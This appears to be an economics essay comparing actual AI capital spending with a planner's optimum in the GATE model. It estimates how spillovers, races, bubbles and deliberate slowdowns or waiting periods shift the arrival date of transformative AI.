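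Imitation is harder to measure because developers don't publish how they train their models. Researchers could estimate the spillover by comparing followers after a leading developer blocks distillation or stops showing the reasoning behind its answers. The estimate would be how much further behind the followers that relied on its models fall than those that didn't. An outside auditor could also compare developers' records of failed and successful training experiments, without revealing them to competitors, to measure how often developers pay for the same discovery. A planner would do this duplicated research only once.

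## What actual AI spending shows

Outsiders can observe what technology companies spend on AI much more easily than the value the companies create for users. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Adding a forecast of $65 billion for Oracle brings the total to about $795 billion, which is 2.5 percent of U.S. output or 0.7 percent of world output.

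That total includes Amazon's warehouses and the companies' spending abroad. In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) count only data centers, the equipment in them and factories for information technology, which puts U.S. spending at about 0.8 percent of the country's output. They report that AI investment worldwide is around $500 billion a year and that the industry expects $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030.

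All of these figures are far below what GATE's planner would spend. The five companies spent $381 billion in 2025, or 1.5 percent of the $25 trillion the planner would spend that year. When the model includes uncertainty and the research wedge, the planner still invests around 15 percent of world output, about 20 times the companies' share of world output in 2026.

### What each explanation for the gap predicts

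Potlogea and Ho's explanations for the gap have different observable consequences, as does the possibility that supply limits hold investment back.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Firms capture little of the value | Users gain far more than they pay, and spending falls furthest short in research that rivals can copy |
| Uncertainty | Spending jumps when new results show how much AI can automate |
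| Supply limits | Chip prices and suppliers' profits rise, and buyers cut plans because deliveries are late |
| Expected regulation or taxes | Spending plans change after political news, and projects move to other countries |
| A wrong model | A given amount of computing power automates less work than GATE calculates |

Low capture could explain the whole gap only if firms captured a very small share of society's return. In the square-root example, firms that invest 1.5 percent as much as the planner capture only 12 percent. Lucking and colleagues' estimates imply that firms capture 24 percent of the return on ordinary corporate research, and the OpenRouter estimates imply that AI developers capture 85 percent.

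There is direct evidence of supply limits. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Aldasoro and colleagues find that U.S. export prices for AI-related goods rose sharply over two years while other export prices barely changed. But GATE already makes fast expansion expensive, so supply limits explain the gap only if they are tighter than those in the model.

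Financing also limits AI spending. GATE's planner can redirect a quarter of world output, while companies have to use their earnings or borrow. The four largest spenders' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Borrowing has grown to fill the gap. Aldasoro and colleagues report that bond sales by AI firms roughly tripled, from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025. If financing is what holds companies back, their spending should respond strongly to interest rates.

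Only some of these explanations mean that the market invests too little. A planner who faced the same uncertainty and chip shortage would also invest less. If GATE's model is wrong, $25 trillion is not the right target. Low capture, where investors receive only a small share of the value AI creates, is the clearest reason the market would invest less than a planner. Expected regulation could be either a mistake or a sensible response to harm.

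### The productivity boom that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter don't compare spending with a planner's choice. They ask how productive AI would have to be for the companies to break even on their last dollar. In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α) · K^α

where z is productivity, K is capital and α is one third. Firms add capital until

α · (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The left side is what another dollar of capital produces in a year. The right side is that dollar's yearly cost, which is the return investors require (15 percent) plus depreciation (25 percent). If productivity rises by a factor m, firms restore the balance by raising capital by the same factor. The growth in capital therefore shows the productivity growth firms believe in, whatever return investors require.

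The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out capital, they had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter put their investment from 2024 through 2027 at $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. They assume that capital jumps to its new level in the first year and that firms then maintain it:

2,452 = 620(m − 1) + 0.25 × 620 + 3 × 0.25 × 620m

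This gives m = 2.7. Because the AI sector made up only about 3 percent of output before the boom, a rise of this size adds 5 percent to GDP by 2030.

The model also allows for later booms of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030, to represent maximum uncertainty. AI's total contribution to GDP by 2030 is 20 percent with one further boom and 58 percent with two. For later years, they infer the probability from share prices. Dividends are about 1 percent of share prices and investors require a return of about 8 percent, so dividends must grow about 7 percent a year. Each boom raises productivity by 169 percent, so the yearly chance of one is 0.07/1.69, or about 4 percent.

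The factor of 2.7 is sensitive to the details. It falls to 2.2 with depreciation of 15 percent, and to 2.0 if spending is counted only through 2026. Following the capital stock year by year, without the initial jump, gives 3.5 by the end of 2027. Higher chip prices lower the factor, because some of the extra dollars then buy no extra capital.

Even the higher figures imply a much smaller change than GATE's planner expects. Companies that expect a boom in one small sector have no reason to spend as much as a planner who expects all work to be automated. Different expectations could therefore explain most of the gap, even without a wedge.

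### Why the inference fails in a race

The calculation assumes that a firm's return on capital comes from what the capital produces. In a race, part of the return is business taken from rivals. Suppose this part was zero in 2022 and has since grown to a share σ of the return on the last dollar. The productivity boom that would justify the same spending is then

m = 2.7 × (1 − σ)^1.5

m is about 1.7 if a quarter of the return comes from rivals, and slightly below one if half does. In the second case, the companies could be spending this much with no productivity boom. The inference still works if σ was just as large in 2022, because σ then cancels out. A race that has intensified since then would undermine the inference, and that is usually what people mean by an AI race.

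Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that racing firms may overinvest. They respond by repeating the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But a company that expects to take over its rivals' customers needs more capital for that reason alone, and the formula counts this as higher productivity. The five companies sell similar computing services, so it is unlikely that Oracle expects three times as large an improvement in technology as Amazon does. An attempt to gain market share explains Oracle's figure more easily. (Amazon's is also low because its 2022 spending included so many warehouses.)

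Share prices provided a rough test of the spending race on September 14, 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed a slowdown in AI development. If the companies were already spending the amount that was best for them as a group, a forced cut would hurt them. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that chipmakers' shares fell that morning, with Nvidia down more than 3 percent, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose between 1 and 2 percent. One analyst explained that the big buyers could stop building and collect returns on what they had already built.

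This fits a contest in which all the companies would gain by cutting spending together, but the evidence is weak. Amazon's shares fell, and oil prices and interest rates were also moving markets that day. Another analyst thought Meta and others would use a pause to catch up with the leading labs, gaining at their rivals' expense. Even a clear result would show only that the companies spend more than a cartel would. It would not show that they spend more than a planner would.

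### How a bubble can have a lasting effect

Companies may also spend heavily because investors overvalue AI. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes how such a mistake could permanently raise the amount of capital in the economy.

In the model, firms invest more when the market value of installed capital is high relative to its replacement cost. AI capital does work that people used to do, which shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. Owners save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower return. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states. In one, capital is scarce and owners require a high return. In the other, capital is more plentiful and the owners' extra saving pays to maintain it. With Caballero's illustrative numbers, which are not estimates, the second state has about 31 percent more capital and 3 percent higher wages. The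 interest rate is 2.6 percent instead of 3.0 percent, and workers' share of income falls from 67 to 62 percent.

Investors with accurate beliefs never move the economy from the low state to the high one. A high share price has to be justified by the profits and price gains that follow, and no path that starts from the low state and leads to the high one provides them at every date. Investors who overestimate returns can start the move. In the model they begin with a belief that capital earns an excess return x₀, and revise it as the extra profits fail to appear:

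x = x₀ / (1 + ht)

where h is how fast they learn and t is time in years. If x₀ is 4 percent and h is 0.5, the belief falls to 2 percent after two years and 1 percent after six. Meanwhile, the investment it causes reduces the amount of optimism needed to keep going.

If the economy builds enough capital before the optimism runs out, share prices fall gradually and the capital stays. If it doesn't, prices drop suddenly and the economy returns to the low state. The economy can therefore build up enough capital under modest optimism that fades slowly, but fail to do so under stronger optimism that fades quickly.

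Caballero doesn't calculate what a planner would choose, so the model doesn't show that the low state has too little investment. It does suggest a reason to think so, since workers gain from capital they didn't pay for. Its owners pay for it by consuming less during the boom and earning less than they expected, and with extreme optimism their loss has no limit. Workers' wages don't fall below their starting level even if the boom fails, but this depends on the model having no unemployment. In a recession like those BIS describes after past booms, workers could lose too.

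### When two errors cancel

If firms ignore some of AI's benefits to others, overestimating their own returns could bring their spending closer to what a planner would choose. In the square-root example, suppose firms see half of society's return, so that a + b = 0.5, and invest 625 when the planner would invest 2,500. If they also expect AI to be twice as valuable as it is, they invest 2,500. If they expect three times its value, they invest 5,625, and society's net gain is 1,875, the same as when they invest 625. If they are even more optimistic, society is worse off than with the original underinvestment.

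A smaller wedge leaves less room for overestimates. If a + b is 0.85, as the OpenRouter estimates imply, an overestimate of 18 percent cancels the wedge, and one of more than 35 percent does more harm than good. If a + b is above 1, any overestimate makes the overinvestment worse.

The two errors also have to affect the same kind of investment. Spillovers mostly reduce research, while a stock market boom also raises spending on chips and data centers. If research and hardware each follow the square-root example, and firms receive half of society's return on research but all of it on hardware, then without a bubble society's net gain is 1,875 from research and 2,500 from hardware, for a total of 4,375. If firms expect double the true value of both, research reaches the right level, but hardware spending is four times too high and its net gain falls to zero, which lowers the total to 2,500.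 The best possible bubble, an overestimate of 20 percent, raises the total only to 4,500, compared with 5,000 for the planner. A subsidy for research alone could achieve 5,000.

Another disadvantage of a bubble in Caballero's model is that the optimism fades, so it has to start out stronger than the economy needs at first. A steady incentive of the right size would bring about the same move with less lost consumption.

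### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On November 5, 2026, the S&P 500 index of large U.S. companies fell 4.4 percent, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Companies that supply data centers had the heaviest losses. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), Nvidia was down 9 percent during the day and its rival AMD 15 percent, while Alphabet and Microsoft were down about 2 percent. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, reached a record.

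The immediate cause of the fall was political, so it does not prove that investors had overvalued AI. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links the fall to votes against data centers two days earlier. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the data center capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028 at risk. Expected regulation can lower share prices and investment even if AI is as valuable as investors thought and the market was investing too little. Higher interest rates and doubts about returns had also been pushing down AI shares for weeks.

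Another fall on December 4 had more to do with demand. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, when the company had expected nearly 20 percent more. OpenAI had also cut the target for its current fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion. Shares in CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI, fell 12 percent. Anthropic's shares rose 4 percent, and Deutscher suggests that investors may have seen OpenAI's difficulties as good for its rival. Shares would move this way if the two companies were competing for the same customers, but a delayed financial filing by Nvidia also affected the market that day.

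The largest companies' spending plans changed little between July and late October. In January, the four largest spenders expected to invest at least $640 billion. In July they expected to invest $720 billion to $745 billion, and in October $720 billion to $740 billion. All four gave the October figures before the November fall. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments. A company with such commitments may take years to cut its spending, even after it decides to. Smaller companies that depend on lenders are likely to cut back first.

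In Caballero's model, share prices eventually fall whether the boom succeeds or fails, so the fall alone doesn't show which is happening. A sudden drop is a sign of failure in the model, but the model leaves out elections and new regulations, which could also cause one. Whether the boom succeeds depends on how much useful capital the companies have built by the time investors' optimism fades, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

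### Why the same spending fits opposite conclusions

A firm's spending depends on the return it expects, which combines how productive AI is, how much of the value the firm keeps, how much it takes from rivals and how far it misjudges all of these. The planner's choice depends on productivity and on harm to others. Spending data reflect the firm's combined expected return but don't show how much each factor contributes to it.

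Wachter and Wachter's equations can illustrate this. Each row of the table is consistent with the same 2.7-fold increase in capital. The "perceived return" is the return firms expect on the last dollar they invest, divided by the return society actually gets from it.

| Perceived return in 2022 | Perceived return in 2027 | True rise in productivity | Market's capital in 2027 compared with the planner's |
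|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | The same |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 times | 0.35 times |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.6 times | The same |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

In the second row, firms have always kept only half of the value they create, and the market has about a third of the capital it should. In the fourth row, a race or a bubble has raised the return firms expect, and the market has nearly twice as much capital as it should. The third row could describe a bubble that exactly offsets earlier underinvestment. Harm to others would lower the planner's amount in every row without changing what the companies spend.

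## Which gap brings transformative AI earlier

Spending figures can't show whether the market invests more or less than a planner would. If firms invest less than the planner in a model such as GATE, they build up effective compute more slowly, and transformative AI arrives later than the model's date. If a race pushes firms to invest more than the planner, it arrives earlier. A planner who also counted the risk of catastrophe would choose a later date than the model's.

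| Difference between the market and the planner | Market's investment | Planner's date as a forecast of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Firms capture too little of the value they create | Below the planner's | Too early |
| Firms race for the lead | Above the planner's | Too late |
| AI's buyers automate too much, which raises developers' revenue | Above the planner's | Too late |
| The planner counts catastrophe and firms mostly don't | Further above the planner's | Later still |

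Each row covers one difference by itself. In the GATE paper, Epoch AI notes that the model can't capture how competition affects firms' decisions to speed up or hold back new capabilities.

### Turning a spending gap into time

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and transformative AI arrives when it reaches some fixed level. An economy that has spent m times as much throughout has m times as much effective compute at every date. It therefore reaches the level earlier by the time that compute takes to grow by a factor of m:

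years gained = ln m / ln G

If effective compute grows fourfold a year, spending 1.5 times as much brings transformative AI forward by ln 1.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.29 years, or about three and a half months.

A more current value of G combines recent spending with GATE's rates of technical progress. The five largest cloud companies expected to invest about 2.1 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If each year a dollar of hardware performs 27.5 percent more computation and software efficiency grows 70 percent, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.1 × 1.275 × 1.7, or about 4.5. At that rate, spending 1.5 times as much gains 3.2 months.

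This estimate of G could be too high because part of the extra spending went on higher chip prices, which add no computing power. It could also be too low because GATE's 70 percent figure for software is cautious. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI cites an estimate that the efficiency of language-model algorithms doubles every eight months, but it uses a slower rate because progress toward automating every task is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. With the faster rate, G is about 7.5 and the gain is 2.4 months.

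The next table applies the 4.5-fold rate to gaps from earlier sections.

| Source of the gap | Market's spending compared with the benchmark | Market's arrival compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's default planner in 2025 and actual spending | 0.015 times | 33 months later |
| Firms that capture half of the value, in the square-root example | 0.25 times | 11 months later |
| OpenRouter estimates, in the square-root example | 0.73 times | 2.5 months later |
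| BIS's baseline for the AI race | 1.5 times | 3 months earlier |
| BIS's estimate with less elastic demand | 3 times | 9 months earlier |

The BIS rows may not describe a gap from a planner at all, since BIS's efficient level may leave out what users gain.

Except in GATE, the gap between planner and market investment shifts the arrival of transformative AI by less than a year, because compute is growing so quickly that a firm or an economy soon makes up a fixed shortfall. Golub expected the effect to be large. Uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI needs has a much larger effect on timelines. At 4.5-fold growth a year, each tenfold increase in compute takes about a year and a half, so GATE's range for full automation, from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, covers about 12 years.

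A spending gap shifts the timing more when effective compute grows more slowly. Companies can't keep doubling their investment for long, because at the recent pace the five companies' spending would rise from 0.7 percent of today's world output to 15 percent in about four years. If spending then stopped growing, the effective compute bought each year would still grow by a factor of 2.2 annually through better hardware and software, and the same 1.5-fold gap would shift the timing by about six months.

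A lasting difference in growth rates, by contrast, adds to the delay every year. Suppose a planner's spending grows by a factor of 2.1 a year and the market's by a factor of 1.5, starting from the same level. If transformative AI needs a thousand times more effective compute, the market reaches it 1.3 years after the planner. If it needs a million times more, the delay is 2.6 years. The date therefore depends more on a wedge's effect on investment growth than on its effect on the starting amount.

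Extra hardware spending mostly raises the level of compute, while extra research spending also raises its growth rate. In GATE, spending 1.5 times as much on research would increase software growth from 70 to 74 percent a year and hardware growth from 27.5 to 29 percent. After five years this would put the economy about six weeks ahead, and after ten years about three months. The gain grows slowly because GATE's default λ is low.

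### What GATE implies about dates

The clearest test of the research wedge would be to compare the date of full automation in two GATE runs that differ only in the wedge. Potlogea and Ho instead compare the default run with the one that combines the wedge with uncertainty and a ban on workers changing tasks, and they don't give the date of full automation for both runs. Growth in the combined run still becomes explosive (more than 30 percent a year) around full automation, but that doesn't show how much later full automation comes or how much of the delay is due to the wedge.

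GATE's default run allows a rough comparison between the planner and the market. World output grows 23 percent in 2027, and growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, so the planner seems to reach that share around 2027. In GATE, automating 30 percent of tasks takes a training run of about 10^29.3 operations of effective compute, if developers also make full use of longer running times. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations. If that figure grew 4.5-fold a year, it would reach the required size in mid-2030, about three years after the planner reaches it.

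This is close to the 33 months in the table, though partly by luck. Rapid expansion makes the planner's hardware more expensive, an effect the table leaves out, but the planner's economy also grows faster and has more to invest.

The same method gives a rough estimate for the wedge alone. Full automation needs a training run about 200 million times larger than the one at the start of 2025. At constant rates of progress, and with spending growing 2.1-fold a year, that takes 12.7 years. A wedge of 10 has the following effects, depending on how GATE applies it:

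| How the wedge works | Software growth per year | Hardware growth per year | Delay to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner undervalues research, but research is as productive as before | 66% | 26% | 3 months |
| Research also becomes less productive | 48% | 19% | 2 years |

Only the three-month delay comes from firms capturing too little value. Both figures were calculated with hardware spending unchanged and without the technical limits in GATE, so an actual run could give somewhat different delays.

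Anyone using GATE to measure the three-month effect would also need to check that the computer has found the planner's best path. Epoch AI warns that errors in this search can make the results unreliable for some settings. An error of a few months in either run could hide the wedge's whole effect.

### Why more money may not bring AI sooner

The conversion from spending to time assumes that 1.5 times the money buys 1.5 times the effective compute for the most advanced model. That may not hold in a race, because rivals divide the money. GATE's planner trains one model. If four developers split the same compute equally and each train their own model, the largest run reaches any given size 11 months later than the planner's. If the race also raises total spending to 1.5 times the planner's, the delay is still about eight months. The developers would have to spend four times as much as the planner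 in total to eliminate it.

Duplicated research has a similar effect because it raises total spending without helping the leading developer learn faster. Firms can therefore overinvest even though the technology arrives late, as in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's example with ten firms.

Some of the extra spending also goes to higher chip prices. If 50 percent more spending raises chip prices by 20 percent, buyers get only 25 percent more chips, and the gain falls from 3.2 months to 1.8 months. The money spent on higher prices goes to chipmakers and their suppliers, who may use it to build factories, which would lower chip prices later.

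Adjustment costs mainly delay the full effect of extra spending. Suppose an economy normally buys new computing hardware each year equal to half its existing stock. With GATE's default costs, 50 percent more money buys only 20 percent more hardware in the first year. If the extra spending continues, the stock eventually becomes 50 percent larger, because the added cost depends on new purchases relative to the existing stock. But getting halfway there takes nearly three years. Extra spending from a race just before transformative AI would therefore change its arrival date much less than the same spending years earlier.

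Developers also use compute to serve customers, which takes 45 percent of each lab's compute in Gan's baseline. If a lab bought 50 percent more compute and used all of the extra to serve customers, its research would not speed up immediately. The added revenue could pay for more research later, so this spending can still bring transformative AI earlier.

Some obstacles can't be overcome with more chips. The GATE paper cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Sequential steps take the same time however many chips a developer owns. Tasks that require physical experiments or real-world experience may also need data that are slow to collect. Epoch AI leaves both limits out of the model and notes that omitting the data limit could make its automation dates too early. If such limits become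 the main constraint, the planner and the market could reach transformative AI at nearly the same time despite very different budgets.

### How spillovers change the date

Spillovers reduce a firm's incentive to pay for research, but they also let each dollar of research help more than one firm. Suppose three labs would each spend $10 billion a year on software research if none could learn from the others. Now suppose each lab learns half of what the other two discover, and no two labs make the same discovery. Each lab then benefits from twice its own spending.

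If the spillovers lead each lab to cut its spending to $6 billion, it still benefits from $12 billion of research, and AI arrives sooner than it would without spillovers. If each cuts its spending to $4 billion, it benefits from only $8 billion of research, and AI arrives later. A planner who kept the original $30 billion budget and shared every result would let each of the three labs use all $30 billion of research.

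Spillovers can therefore bring transformative AI earlier in the market while widening the gap between the market's date and the planner's. With λ at 0.4, the three labs that spend $6 billion each improve their software 8 percent faster than labs that share nothing, while the planner's labs improve theirs 55 percent faster. Even if spillovers lead firms to do too little research, preventing spillovers wouldn't necessarily speed up AI.

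The timing also depends on who learns from whom. When a follower copies a leader's model, the follower reaches a given capability sooner, but the leader learns nothing new. Transformative AI arrives earlier only if the leader also learns from others. If the leader invests less because it expects others to copy its work, transformative AI arrives later, even though more developers reach it soon after the first.

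Gan's result on publication depends on how much labs gain by pooling their findings. The model uses the average of the labs' published research, so three labs that share everything advance no faster than one lab working alone at the same rate. If their research added up instead, and all three kept putting half their compute into it, sharing would shorten the takeoff from 18 months to 12.5. The labs in Gan's model would respond by slowing to the pace of the common rule, but developers with other reasons to hurry might not.

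### How much a deliberate slowdown delays AI

A planner who counts catastrophe can delay AI by moving compute away from capability research, without buying fewer chips. Gan gives a formula for the length of this delay. Getting through the takeoff requires a fixed amount of accumulated research, allowing for the help that better models give. If a lab's research share is x, the takeoff lasts T months, where

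2^(T/12) = 1 + (0.50/x)^(1/2) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The 18 and 0.50 describe a lab that puts half its compute into research and finishes in 18 months. The square root appears because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year, and the left side doubles because of the square root.

When x is 0.25, the right side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by about four months.

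| Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months |
| 5% | 33 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months |

The research share implied by a 69-month takeoff can be found by working backward through the equation. The left side is 2^(69/12), or 53.8. Subtracting one and dividing by 1.828 gives 28.9, whose square is 834. The research share is therefore 0.50/834, or 0.06 percent, which matches the share Gan reports for the common rule.

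Under the simple conversion for spending gaps, halving research compute would cause a six-month delay if total compute grows fourfold a year. Gan's delay is shorter because the lab slows down only once the takeoff begins, so it keeps all its earlier progress. For very long takeoffs, the delay from each further halving approaches six months.

Cutting research by a factor of more than 800 adds only 51 months, but this assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate. Over 69 months, each lab's compute would grow about 2,900-fold. Even if hardware improved 27.5 percent a year, the labs would have to increase their spending on it about 700-fold. Starting from a combined $100 billion a year, they would end up spending around $70 trillion, most of today's world output. Investors would be unlikely to pay for that while research made almost no progress. If compute doubled only once a year, a lab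 with the same 0.06 percent share would take 105 months, assuming a full-speed takeoff still lasted 18 months.

The delay the labs would choose together also depends on the catastrophe risk and on how long a full-speed takeoff lasts. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, Gan's common rule sets the research share at 0.72 percent, and by the formula the takeoff lasts 48 months. If the risk stays at 75 percent but a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the rule extends it to 84 months. Across these two cases and the original one, the rule delays arrival by two and a half to four and a quarter years, much longer than the few months that low capture or racing produced in the spending calculations. But the argument for such a long delay depends on Gan's assumption that labs learn a lot about safety while they wait.

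### What one developer's restraint does

The first arrival of transformative AI depends on the fastest developer, so a slowdown by one of several close rivals may change the date very little. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The arrival formula gives 20 months for these two to finish, so the first arrival is delayed by only two months, while the lab that slowed down is delayed by 51. If that lab cuts its research to 5 percent instead, its rivals choose 44 percent and finish less than a month later than they otherwise would have.

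However, Gan finds that a small slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up slightly when the prize for leadership is small compared with what the labs would keep anyway.

For example, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading U.S. companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

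The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run but can keep improving its methods in the meantime because it didn't stop its other research. The estimate covers only the training delay, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it further.

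The delay may affect competition more than it affects when transformative AI arrives. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, so Anthropic could lose customers or its lead, while the world gains two or three days before transformative AI arrives.

Rules that apply to every new model have a larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes a waiting period before a developer can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The table gives the delays that Lifland reports from the AI Futures Project's model.

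| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. The estimates for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. The delay to the later milestone is longer than the waiting period because the wait applies again to each new model.

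Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

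Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waiting periods would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement between countries. Amodei puts the U.S. lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If U.S. developers alone adopted Gan's common rule and Chinese developers kept racing, transformative AI would arrive perhaps 6 to 12 months later, and a Chinese developer would build it first. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying U.S. models, because they would have less to copy.
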